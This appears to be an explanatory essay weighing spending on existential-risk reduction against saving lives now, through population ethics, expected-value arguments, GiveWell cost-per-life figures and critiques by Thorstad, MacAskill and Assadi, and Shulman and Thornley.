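# Trade-offs between reducing existential risk and preventing present-day death and suffering

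## What competes with what when someone tries to reduce existential risk?

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, such as a collapse of civilisation from which no later generation recovers. Existential risk is the chance of this happening, though people also call possible causes, such as nuclear weapons or advanced artificial intelligence (AI), "existential risks". Some governments, charities and researchers spend money and time on lowering the probability of such a catastrophe. Much of that money and time could instead go towards preventing death and suffering among people alive today. Some measures against existential risk also hold back useful technology or restrict what people may do. People disagree about when, if ever, the reduction in risk is worth these losses.

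Because the definition includes the word "permanently", a nuclear war that killed billions of people would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one if humanity may recover from it. Philosophers dispute the exact definition. Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether to judge an event by how the future in fact turns out or by how its prospects looked at the time, and whether the loss that matters is of potential or of expected value. Extinction is the clearest case, and most of the arguments use it.

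### Parfit's three outcomes

In the last section of the last chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Much of the passage's later influence came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. The movement's online forum discusses the passage early in its entry *Derek Parfit*.

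Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Nobody disputes that each is worse than the one before. Parfit thought most people would say the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he believed the difference between 99% and 100% was much greater.

Parfit's answer looks odd if we count only deaths. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the world's population at 8.2 billion. A war that killed 99% of people would kill about 8.1 billion and leave 82 million, and a war that killed everyone would kill those 82 million as well. The step from peace to 99% killed, which Parfit thought smaller, therefore adds 99 times as many deaths as the step from 99% to 100%. His ranking needs something besides deaths to support it, and the obvious candidate is everyone who would have come later. Eighty-two million survivors could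 rebuild, and their descendants might go on living for a very long time, but none of those descendants would exist if everyone died.

### Whose lives count

The main moral disagreement in this subject is how much weight to give descendants who would never be born. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) distinguishes two views. A person-affecting view, as he defines it, counts the interests of people who exist now. An impersonal view also counts all future generations, whose existence depends on what people do today.

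Saving a child from malaria with a bed net is good on both the person-affecting and impersonal views. The views differ on how bad it would be if a disease left everyone alive today sterile but otherwise unharmed. On the person-affecting view, the loss would be the suffering of present people, who would grieve at having no children and face a hard old age with nobody younger to do the work. That suffering is only a small part of the loss on the impersonal view, because all future generations would be lost too.

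(Philosophers also use "person-affecting" for a wider family of views, some of which count future people so long as they are going to exist anyway. The narrow version is harsher than many of its sympathisers would like. Taken strictly, it gives no weight to a child who will be born next year.)

Both views need a way to handle chance, because a donor or a government can rarely choose between peace and annihilation and can at most shift the odds. The usual method is to calculate expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A project with a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 people, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 100 lives. By that standard, it is better than a project certain to save 50 people and worse than one certain to save 200.

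In *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good*, Holden Karnofsky applies this tool to the impersonal view. The piece is an argument between a utilitarian version of himself, who wants to maximise total well-being, and a non-utilitarian version. The utilitarian supposes that if humanity avoids extinction, there is a 1% chance that 10^18 people will eventually live, which gives an expected 10^16 people. Someone who lowered the chance of extinction by "1% of 1% of 1% of 1%", or one in 100 million, would then add an expected 100 million lives. By working on today's problems, the same person might at the very best prevent 10,000 untimely deaths.

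His opponent accepts the multiplication but denies that raising the odds that someone will exist benefits that person, so he leaves the 10^16 people out of the sum. He still cares how well future people live, for example in the changed climate of the next century, but he sees no gain in there being more of them.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit looked for Theory X, his name for an account of beneficence with acceptable implications in every case, but he reported that he had not found it. He thought most people believe that additional good lives add value only up to some limit in any one period. He argued that this limit leads to absurd results if there is no matching limit on the badness of suffering. He was therefore much more confident in his verdict on the three outcomes than in any general theory he could offer to support it.

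People who give great weight to the generations that extinction would prevent, and think present choices can affect them, tend to accept longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on the impersonal view, even very long delays in technology could be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk.

### Three kinds of loss

Present people can lose out in three ways: help goes elsewhere, a benefit comes late, or someone imposes a burden on them.

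Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach, two critics of longtermism, write in the Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022) that resources used to prepare for future pandemics cannot also treat today's preventable diseases. Economists call this an opportunity cost: the good that the same money, work or time would have done elsewhere. Its size depends on what the resources would actually have been used for. If a government would otherwise have spent its pandemic budget on a motorway, malaria patients lose nothing by the choice.

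Some funders make the comparison explicitly. Coefficient Giving, a large American foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, promised $300 million for 2023 to 2025 to programmes that the charity evaluator GiveWell recommends. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* records this as $100 million a year. When it renewed its support, Coefficient Giving said it believed, based on GiveWell's estimates, that the money had saved over 100,000 lives. It also said it expected its 2026 funding to bring the cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's marginal grants roughly level with its own bar for funding, the point past which it judges that another dollar would do more good elsewhere.

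Reducing existential risk can also delay benefits to people alive today. Some laboratories study lethal pathogens, or create new ones, so that treatments will be ready before a pandemic comes. A ban on that work would remove the chance that one of the new pathogens escapes, but it would also postpone any treatments the work might have produced, harming people who fell ill in the meantime. The largest claimed loss from delay concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all fields. Bostrom points out that if such a system would cure most diseases, people would go on dying of ordinary causes during every year spent waiting for a safer one.

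Kaspersen and Wallach give a deliberately extreme example of the burdens that reducing existential risk could impose. They imagine a proposal to devote a quarter of all human resources to stopping asteroids and comets, with governments ordering universities to work on tracking technology and requisitioning factories to make missile parts. They call this absurd because a strike may not threaten humanity for millions of years, though they think asteroid defence deserves some fraction of the world's resources. Taxes to pay for asteroid defence would be a milder burden, as would surveillance to catch anyone who builds a pathogen in secret.

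Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think the arrival of superintelligence would almost certainly doom humanity, have seriously proposed something of this kind. They want a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Such a ban would combine all three losses. It would stop people from doing work they have chosen, delay whatever good the technology might do, and require governments to pay for enforcement.

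An argument that excuses one of these losses may not excuse another. A donor who picks asteroid defence over bed nets takes nothing from anybody, unlike a government that seizes a factory. Two questions from the Carnegie Council essay, who should make the sacrifice and who gets to decide, are much harder to answer for the seizure than for a private gift.

### How large the present loss is

Bostrom writes that 170,000 people die each day from disease, ageing and other causes. United Nations data support this figure. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023), a page the authors keep updated, reports 63 million deaths in 2025, or about 173,000 a day. The 2025 number is a projection, because the underlying series, Our World in Data's *Number of deaths*, has estimates only up to 2023.

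This total matters mainly for the argument about delay. Many of those 63 million people died in old age of conditions that current medicine cannot cure. More money for today's health programmes would not have saved them, but a technology that could cure those conditions might have.

Child deaths are a better guide to what money can do now. WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows as 4.9 million children die* (2026) puts the number of children under five who died in 2024 at 4.9 million, of whom 2.3 million were newborns. Proven, low-cost measures and decent health care could have prevented most of these deaths. Malaria was the largest single killer of children who had survived their first month, causing 17% of deaths in that group. Yearly child deaths have fallen by more than half since 2000, but the decline has slowed sharply since 2015.

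The GiveWell report offers a rough way to make "most" more precise. Out of every 1,000 children born in low- and middle-income countries, 40.8 die before the age of five, compared with 5.1 in high-income countries. If poorer countries had the death rate of rich ones, seven in every eight of their child deaths would not happen. That is a generous upper limit on what a donor could hope to achieve, because rich countries also have better hospitals, better water supplies and higher incomes.

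### The $100 million example

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, gives the average cost of saving a life through the grants GiveWell directed to four programmes in 2022–2024. The cost was about $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash payments to caregivers who bring babies for vaccination, and $5,500 for bed nets.

An older GiveWell calculation for nets shows how such a figure is reached. GiveWell estimated that the nets bought with a $4,500 donation would lower deaths in the population they covered from 12 a year to about 11.4, averting 0.6 deaths a year. The nets last 2.1 years on average, so the total is 1.3 deaths averted. GiveWell then lowered this to one because other funders respond to a donation by moving some of their own money to other programmes.

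At these costs, $100 million saves about 18,000 lives if it all goes on nets and about 29,000 if it all goes on vitamin A. A round $5,000 a life gives 20,000. GiveWell's most recent totals agree closely: in its 2025 year it directed $427 million and expected to save about 86,000 lives, which works out at just under $5,000 each. (The 86,000 leaves out grants whose main aim was something other than preventing deaths, while the $427 million includes them, so the life-saving grants did somewhat better than that.)

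The next $100 million may do less good than the average $100 million. In 2025 GiveWell generally considered programmes that it rated at least 8 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, and the money it spent averaged about 16 times the benchmark. A fund that could find only programmes at the threshold would do about half as much good per dollar, and might save closer to 10,000 people. GiveWell (2017) also says that its estimates cannot include every cost and benefit of a programme. Still, 20,000 lives is a reasonable working estimate and is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of ten.

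Suppose a fund has $100 million, the amount Coefficient Giving promised for each of those three years. It can either save about 20,000 people who would otherwise die in the next few years or pay for work that lowers the probability of human extinction by some small amount, *p*.

Here *p* is an absolute change in probability. Hypothetical work that lowered the risk of extinction over a century from 2% to 1.9% would have a *p* of 0.001, although the relative reduction would be 5%. In expected value, the choice is between 20,000 lives and *p* multiplied by what extinction would destroy. That loss is the lives of the 8.2 billion people who exist now on the person-affecting view, and also the lives of everyone who would have come after them on the impersonal view.

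GiveWell can cite many high-quality studies of what nets do, but nobody can run a trial on extinction or count the extinctions that a grant has prevented, so any value for *p* has to come from argument and judgement. That value could even be negative. For example, a laboratory that creates a new pathogen to develop a treatment may let the pathogen escape before the treatment exists.

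## How can a small cut in extinction risk outweigh thousands of deaths now?

The $100 million fund can save about 20,000 people or lower the probability of extinction by *p*. The impersonal case for lowering the risk has five premises:

- The future may hold a vast number of people.
- Their lives would, on the whole, be good.
- More good lives make the world better.
- People alive today can lower the risk of extinction.
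- Where outcomes are uncertain, expected value should guide the choice.

If all five hold, even a tiny *p* can be worth more than 20,000 lives. The argument gives malaria deaths full weight, and even doubling that weight would hardly change the conclusion, because the number of future lives at stake is so large.

### Safety before speed

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains 10^13 stars and that each star could support 10^10 people. On these assumptions, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for each second of delay in settling the supercluster. The estimate rises to about 10^29 lives a second if computers can run conscious minds. The "waste" in the title is this loss from delay, but later writers usually use the phrase for the value lost if expansion fails or goes badly, according to the EA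 Forum's *astronomical waste* entry.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed in developing technology, although a utilitarian might take those figures as a reason to develop it as fast as possible. He reasoned that extinction would eliminate the whole future, while a delay would lose only the years of delay. He claimed that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

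His reason is that galaxies last for billions of years. Suppose a settled universe would produce the same value every year for *T* years. Starting *D* years late loses a fraction *D*/*T* of the total, while reducing the risk by one percentage point gains 1% of it. The loss equals the gain when *D* is 1% of *T*, or 10 million years if *T* is a billion years. A longer-lived universe would justify a longer delay.

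The calculation gives a life ten million years from now the same value as a life today. Bostrom acknowledged in the same paper that people who care only about those already alive would have to weigh speed against safety, because everyone now alive would die during a long delay.

For utilitarians who count everyone, he summarised the conclusion as "Minimize existential risk!" He later proposed a more general rule of thumb called Maxipok, which MacAskill and Assadi (2026) quote and argue against in *Beyond Existential Risk*. Under Maxipok, anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Following it literally would mean spending the whole $100 million on whatever lowered the risk most, however many malaria deaths the money could have prevented.

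### What future lives cost

Bostrom wanted only to show that the number of future lives at stake was huge. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) tried to estimate what it costs to save a future life and compare that with the cost of saving a present one.

The argument begins with estimates of how many people could live in the future. If humanity stays on Earth, with 10 billion lives a century, and lasts a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species, there will be 10^14 future lives. If it settles the solar system, there could be 10^27, and if digital minds fill the Milky Way, there could be 10^45.

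The largest possible futures contribute most of the expected number of future lives. A 50% chance that humanity has no future only halves that number, while a 0.01% chance that people settle the Milky Way adds at least 10^32 to it. Greaves and MacAskill therefore think any reasonable estimate is at least 10^24. They also understand why a reader might distrust a figure that depends on small chances of very speculative futures, so they repeat their calculations with 10^18 and with 10^14. The 10^14 figure counts only ordinary life on Earth.

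Next they estimate what spending on each risk could achieve. For pandemics, they put the risk of extinction over the next century at about 1 in 22,000 and suppose that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut that risk by 1%. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of a catastrophe as bad as extinction or worse, and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would avert 1% of such catastrophes. For asteroids, they estimate that finding the remaining objects more than 10 km across would cost at most $1.2 billion. The table gives the expected number of lives for every $100 spent.

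| Use of $100 | If 10^24 future lives | If 10^18 | If 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's asteroid survey up to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bed nets, at $4,000 a life | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the lowest estimate, the break-even *p* for the $100 million fund is 20,000 divided by 10^14, or one in five billion. If the money would lower the risk by less than that, the fund should buy nets.

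At the prices in the table, spending $100 million on pandemic preparedness lowers the risk by slightly less than one in five billion, so it does about as well as the nets. Spending the same amount on looking for asteroids adds an expected 30 lives. Spending it on AI safety lowers the risk by one in a million, which adds an expected 100 million lives, or 5,000 times as many as the nets would save.

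When the speculative futures are excluded, spending on the long term clearly beats nets only in the case of AI, where the evidence is weakest. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on what AI safety work achieves. If the 0.1% and the 1% are each about 70 times too high, nets do equally well. Nets would do better well before both figures fell to 0.001%, a view that Greaves and MacAskill reject as unreasonable, though they concede that this is contentious. Their estimate also covers the first billion dollars spent in a field they called extremely neglected, so later money probably achieves less.

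### If extra lives add nothing

All of these figures depend on the premise that more good lives make the world better. Without it, the 10^14 drops out of the calculation, as the 10^16 did for the non-utilitarian in Karnofsky's dialogue. Reducing the risk may still be worthwhile for the sake of present people alone, but that requires a separate calculation with much smaller numbers.

Greaves and MacAskill accept that their case for preventing extinction may need the premise that it is good to create extra people. They reply that some catastrophes would leave a vast population alive. For example, an authoritarian government might use superintelligent AI to entrench itself for as long as civilisation lasts, and its subjects could be very numerous. Improving such a future would make life better in a population that was going to be large anyway, and someone can value that without accepting the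 premise. People who hold the strictest person-affecting views would still disagree, because different individuals would exist in each version of the future. Greaves and MacAskill find those views implausible for that reason. Their reply supports longtermism, but it gives no reason to prevent extinction.

Discounting future welfare would weaken the argument nearly as much as denying that extra lives count. Suppose a benefit counts for 1% less with each year that passes before it arrives. If 10 billion people live each century, all future lives together then count for only about as much as 10 billion lives today, however long humanity lasts. Greaves and MacAskill agree that even a modest discount defeats their argument. Nearly all moral philosophers reject such a discount, but in a survey of economists with expertise on the subject, 38% endorsed a zero rate.

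### Averages and background populations

On other theories, extra people matter but their welfare does not simply add up. Average utilitarianism, for example, ranks worlds by average welfare. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) begins with a case that seems to count against longtermism. Ten billion people each have a welfare of 1. Someone can either raise them all to 2 or create any number of new people with a welfare of 1.5. A total utilitarian would create the new people if there were enough of them, but an average utilitarian would always help the existing people, because no number of new people at 1.5 can raise the average to 2.

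Tarsney and Thomas argue that this changes once the average includes everyone whom the choice does not affect. They compare avoiding catastrophe, which adds 10^17 future people with a welfare of 2, with raising the welfare of the 10^10 people in the current generation from 1 to 1.5. If nobody else has ever existed, avoiding catastrophe raises the average from 1 to almost 2, while helping the current generation raises it to 1.5. The first gain is only about twice the second.

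If there is also a background population of 10^13 creatures whose average welfare is zero, the current generation is only a thousandth of the total, so giving each of its members half a unit more barely moves the average. The 10^17 future people still raise the average almost to 2 because they far outnumber everyone else. The ratio between the two gains therefore rises from 2 to about 4,000. With a background population of 10^20, it rises to about 40 million, the same as under a theory that adds up welfare.

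The real background population includes the about 10^11 humans who have ever lived. If mammals count too, Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10^17 have lived since the dinosaurs went extinct. Weighting each mammal less for its smaller brain and shorter life reduces the figure to roughly 2 × 10^13, which is still thousands of times the number of people now alive.

Under average utilitarianism, whether to buy bed nets can depend on how many mammals lived and died long ago, which is odd. An average utilitarian could avoid this by counting only creatures that present choices can still affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this gives up the idea of making the world as a whole better. It can also give two people who hold the same theory conflicting aims simply because they act at different times. Many readers will think the oddity counts against average utilitarianism.

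The result also depends on future people being better off than the background average. If they were worse off, the same reasoning would make a vast future population astronomically bad. Tarsney and Thomas describe any claim they could make about the background population's welfare as enormously speculative. They do show, however, that rejecting total utilitarianism is not enough by itself to escape the argument.

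### Thorstad's corrections

Other critics accept the ethical assumptions but dispute the calculations. Thorstad (2023) grants in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that extra good lives add value and that expected value should guide the choice, but argues that longtermists overstate the value of reducing risk, often by several orders of magnitude.

He first challenges a claim Bostrom made in 2013. Bostrom said that if 10^16 people are still to come, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. The multiplication is correct, but the cut has to apply to cumulative risk, the chance that an existential catastrophe happens at any time in the next billion years.

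If the extinction risk in each century is *r*, humanity survives ten million centuries with probability (1 − *r*)^10,000,000. That probability reaches even a millionth of a percentage point only if *r* falls to about two in a million. Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15–20%. If it would otherwise stay that high, Bostrom's seemingly tiny cut requires making this century and every later one about 100,000 times safer. No grant today could achieve that, but people can plausibly lower the risk in their own century and perhaps in the next few.

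How much that is worth depends on the background risk, meaning all the dangers that the grant leaves in place. If humanity survives this century, it can expect about four more centuries if the risk of extinction in each later one is 20%, and about 99 if it is 1%. Thorstad uses this reasoning to revise Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate. Dividing the fund's 20,000 lives by each of his figures gives a new break-even *p*.

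| Risk of extinction per century | Expected future lives | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|---|
| None for a million years | 10^14 | 1 in 5 billion |
| 0.1% | 10^13 | 1 in 500 million |
| 1% | 10^12 | 1 in 50 million |
| 20% | 4 × 10^10 | 1 in 2 million |

If extinction risk stays high, any one cut in it is worth less, because humanity will probably survive one danger only to succumb to another before long. Thorstad points out that longtermists who stress how much danger humanity is in may therefore be weakening their own case.

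Thorstad's treatment of pandemics shows the effect most clearly. In a model by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, a $250 billion programme cuts the risk of biological extinction by 1% in every century for a million years. On one of their three estimates of that risk, the programme costs $18–50 for each year of life it adds. If the total risk from all causes is 20% a century, the cost rises to $7,100–20,000. If the programme also lowers the risk only in its own century, the cost becomes $35,000–100,000. Many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars, so they might still approve the programme at close to $35,000. Thorstad's benchmark for global health is about $100 per year of life, so a donor with that option would not fund the programme.

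The result is different for AI, where Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply that spending $100 million lowers extinction risk by one in a million. Even with a 20% risk in every century, that reduction is worth about 40,000 lives, twice what the nets would save. Their figure of 0.1% for the danger from AI was also deliberately cautious, and they report that expert judgement tends to fall between 1% and 10%. If the danger is 10%, and $1 billion would still avert 1% of it, then $100 million is worth about 4 million lives. Thorstad's correction removes the astronomical advantage, but much remains uncertain about what the spending would achieve.

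Thorstad also objects that longtermists estimate how many people a place could support instead of how many are likely to live there. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than 5 in 1965, and most demographers expect the world's population to peak this century and then shrink. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. With 30 billion future people, the break-even *p* is about one in 1.5 million.

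Settling other stars would not necessarily restore the vast numbers. In a model by Tarsney, humanity spreads outwards at a tenth of the speed of light, and lowering extinction risk beats global health if the continuing risk is below about 1.34% a century. Thorstad changes the model so that each colony grows for a thousand years before it sends out another. This makes settlement 20 times slower, and the continuing risk then has to be below about 0.145% a century for lowering extinction risk to beat global health.

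Projections of fertility over many centuries are shaky, though, and Thorstad invites readers to apply their own doubts. The expected number of future lives can also be far higher than a best guess of 30 billion. Anyone who sees even a 1% chance of 10 billion lives a century for a million years should expect at least 10^12, unless background risk lowers the figure. We can't infer much about digital minds from human birth rates either. Thorstad grants that a digital population designed to value expansion would be much more likely than humans to fill the space available to it.

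### Will the danger pass?

The main reply to the problem of background risk is that the danger may be temporary. On the "time of perils" hypothesis, which the philosopher Toby Ord defends, existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.001% in every century afterwards. Getting humanity through this century then secures about 95% of the original 10^14 lives, and the break-even *p* returns to roughly one in five billion.

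For that to happen, the risk has to fall 20,000-fold and stay low for a million years. Settling other planets might help, since an accident on one planet would no longer kill everyone. Institutions strong enough to stop anybody from building a lethal pathogen might also help. But it isn't obvious that either would protect against every danger, and a disaster that started with hostile AI could presumably spread to other planets.

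Thorstad doubts that later generations would keep extinction risk low. Each would have to make the sacrifices that caution requires but would receive only a small share of the benefit, and earlier generations could not punish it for being careless. If the target is a risk of one in a million per century, a single careless generation that runs a one-in-ten risk adds about as much risk as 100,000 centuries at the target.

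A longtermist does not have to be confident that extinction risk will fall. A person might be 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% a century and see a 1% chance that it will fall almost to zero. They should still expect about 10^12 future lives, about 25 times as many as if they were certain that it would stay at 20%. This is a strong reply to Thorstad if expected value is the right guide, but about 96% of the expected value comes from a possibility that the person thinks very unlikely.

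### Tiny chances of vast value

Many people stop trusting expected value when very small probabilities decide the choice. If there are 10^24 lives to come, then by expected value the fund should let 20,000 people die for any *p* above one in 50 billion billion. With more future lives, an even smaller *p* would be enough. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Greaves and MacAskill show that their argument holds under several changes to its moral assumptions, but they say it may depend on how it treats very small probabilities.

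The chance that one donor's money prevents extinction is tiny because the donor pays for a tiny part of the work. Thousands of donors or a few governments together could reduce the risk by more than a negligible amount. Pooling money doesn't raise the chance that humanity fills the galaxy, yet nearly all the value in the 10^24 estimate depends on that happening. The objection to relying on small probabilities is therefore much stronger against that estimate than against the 10^14 estimate, which requires only that humanity stay on Earth at about its present size for as long as mammal species usually last.

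MacAskill and Assadi discuss theories on which more well-being always makes the world better, but by less and less, so that total value never passes a fixed limit. On these theories, a small enough chance of even the best possible future is not worth a large loss that is certain. To show why such theories are appealing, they describe a future in which 100 billion people at a time live wonderfully happy lives in freedom and peace. By ordinary moral intuition, this future does not seem worth giving up for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

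One problem with the ceiling is that what someone should do today would depend on how much well-being existed in ancient societies or exists on distant planets, since that determines how close the world already is to the limit. If a great deal exists elsewhere, humans can change the total only slightly, and the theory has much the same practical implications as one without a ceiling.

MacAskill and Assadi find it very implausible that badness has a limit, because making a hellish world ten times larger seems to make it many times worse. But if a theory puts a low limit on goodness and none on badness, even a minuscule chance of a universe full of suffering would outweigh all the good the future could contain, and the theory would favour human extinction.

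A cruder remedy is to ignore all probabilities below some cut-off, but someone would have to choose the cut-off. If it applied to each grant separately, a worthwhile project could be judged worthless because the charity asked for the money in smaller grants, each with a chance of preventing extinction that fell below the cut-off.

### When survival costs too much

MacAskill and Assadi object to Maxipok because it reduces the far future to whether an existential catastrophe happens. They do not dispute the view that the far future matters most.

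In their main example, small terrorist groups have acquired weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also entrench authoritarian control and reduce moral and cultural diversity, making the whole future 5% less valuable. If a free future is worth 100, the expected value without the world government is 99% of that, or 99. With the world government, humanity is certain to survive, but the future is worth only 95. Following maxipok would mean choosing the world government, even though it is the worse option. The world government would be the better option only if the risk it removed were more than 5%.

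Maxipok would be a reliable rule if such cases never arose. Bostrom suggested that they might be rare because many civilisations that start out good enough may drift over time towards the best possible future. On this view, almost every future is either excellent or close to worthless, and people can only change how likely each kind is.

MacAskill and Assadi reply with the case of an immortal dictator who controls the whole world. The dictator might learn what is morally best and not care, or might deliberately avoid finding out. They also think different groups may divide up the resources of space and put them to better and worse uses, so the future could have any value between the two extremes.

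A defender of Maxipok could still argue that nothing short of an existential catastrophe has lasting effects, since dictatorships and world wars have always passed. MacAskill and Assadi think advanced AI could change this, because a government could have it enforce a constitution, and it could copy itself and check the copies against the original for as long as civilisation lasts. They think some set of values or institutions is at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct. That is a judgement about technology nobody has built, and they offer no calculation for it.

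MacAskill and Assadi still want people to give great weight to the far future and regard reducing existential risk as important, so their argument is not a case for bed nets. It applies to the burdens that governments might impose to prevent a catastrophe. Under Maxipok, the harms of a worldwide surveillance system count for almost nothing if the system makes extinction slightly less likely. But if the system could become permanent, it could burden every later generation too, which longtermists should count as a large harm. One of their proposals is to write reauthorisation clauses into major international treaties, so that the treaties lapse unless governments renew them.

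## Does reducing existential risk still come first if only people alive now count?

Someone who takes the narrow person-affecting view still has a strong reason to prevent extinction, because it would kill 8.2 billion people who are alive now. On this view, the break-even *p* for the $100 million fund is 20,000 divided by 8.2 billion, or about 2.4 in a million. If lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point costs about $410 billion, the expected cost per present life saved is the same as for bed nets.

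This break-even is about 12,000 times the one in five billion that follows from Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate of the future population, but only about five times the one in two million that follows if extinction risk stays at 20% in every century. Thorstad's point about background risk is also much weaker here, because a continuing risk of 20% a century cuts the remaining life expectancy of someone with 44 years left by only about 5%.

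### The cost-benefit case for governments

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the United States should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people.

Shulman and Thornley start with Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war, which they assume would kill at least 5 billion people. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. That is about 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. Since 5 billion deaths would be at least five-ninths of the world's population, the average American has about a 1% chance of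 dying in one within ten years. They estimate that this is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

They then propose measures for the decade. To guard against pandemics, the government would pay for prototype vaccines, better protective equipment and a network that tests waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. It would also take nuclear missiles off hair-trigger alert and fund research on AI safety and governance. They budget $400 billion, though the itemised costs total about $320 billion. They assume the measures would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

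Comparing this with the cost requires a price for preventing a death. American agencies use the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from what people pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. That is the low end of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, and its main figure was $11.8 million.

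The calculation then has three steps:

- Lowering the risk by 0.1 points lowers each American's chance of dying by about 0.055 points. In a population of 330 million, that saves an expected 181,500 lives.
- At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the government pays at the start and the benefit comes only after ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces this to $646 billion.

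The benefit is about 1.6 times the cost. Around 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive in 2025, and their share of the benefit, about $517 billion, covers the cost on its own.

Shulman and Thornley chose these inputs to be cautious. They think a reduction of 0.5 points is a better estimate. With that estimate, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

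The weak point is the estimate of how much the measures would reduce risk, which is a judgement. They ask the reader to imagine an enormous set of worlds that fit everything we know about our own, and claim that the measures would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. They call this a low bar. If Ord's estimates are right, it means removing about a twentieth of the decade's risk, which sounds modest, but their preferred figure of 0.5 points means removing more than a quarter. If his estimates are ten times too high, even 0.1 points would be more than half of the decade's risk.

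The pandemic measures have firmer support, and they make up more than 90% of the itemised cost. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics about that bad have come roughly once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures would cost. This argument relies on a judgement that the measures would prevent one such pandemic in five, but not on any estimate of the probability of an unprecedented disaster.

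The result also depends on the dollar value placed on a year of healthy life. American researchers often cite $50,000 as the limit for medical care that adds one such year. Shulman and Thornley consider that limit out of date and calculate that, at $100,000 a year, lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth about $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At $50,000, the programme as a whole costs more than it is worth on the cautious estimate, though they believe many of its parts would still be worth their cost.

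### What else could the money buy?

Dividing $400 billion by 181,500 gives about $2.2 million for each American life, far less than the $7 million or more that the government will pay to prevent a death on the roads. Worldwide, a 0.1-point reduction saves an expected 5 million people, at $80,000 each. If the reduction is 0.5 points, the cost falls to $16,000 each.

The best global health charities save lives for about $5,000 each. To match them, the $400 billion programme would have to lower the decade's risk by 1.6 of its 1.85 percentage points. The programme can therefore be an excellent use of money by the standards of American safety regulation but a poor one for a donor willing to help anyone in the world. The standards differ because the value of a statistical life measures what people will pay for their own safety, which depends on how much money they have, so the gap does not show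 that an American life matters 1,400 times as much as the life of a child with malaria.

However, the charities could not spend $400 billion and still save lives at that price. At $5,000 per life, the money would save 80 million lives, but at the current rate only about 49 million children under five will die in the next ten years. GiveWell expects its grants to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, while spending on the catastrophe programme would average $40 billion a year. A government choosing how to spend the whole sum would have to compare the programme with much less efficient health spending.

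The $100 million fund is small enough to spend entirely on the best charities, but it could also support only the most cost-effective parts of the risk-reduction programme. Shulman and Thornley allow at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. If that work produced half of the 0.1-point reduction in risk, it would save people alive now for $4,000 each, slightly less than it costs the charities to save a life. If it produced a tenth, the cost would be $20,000 each. Shulman and Thornley do not say how much of the reduction comes from each measure, so their calculation is not enough to decide what the fund should do.

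### Can the argument leave out future people?

Scott Alexander (2022), in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, claims that caring about future people rarely changes what anyone should do in practice. Alexander, a blogger read widely among effective altruists, points out that an AI disaster, a pandemic or a nuclear war in the next few decades might kill "you and everyone you know". Most people can see why that matters without first deciding what they owe to people in the year 30,000. (He thinks philosophers who really are motivated by the far future should say so.)

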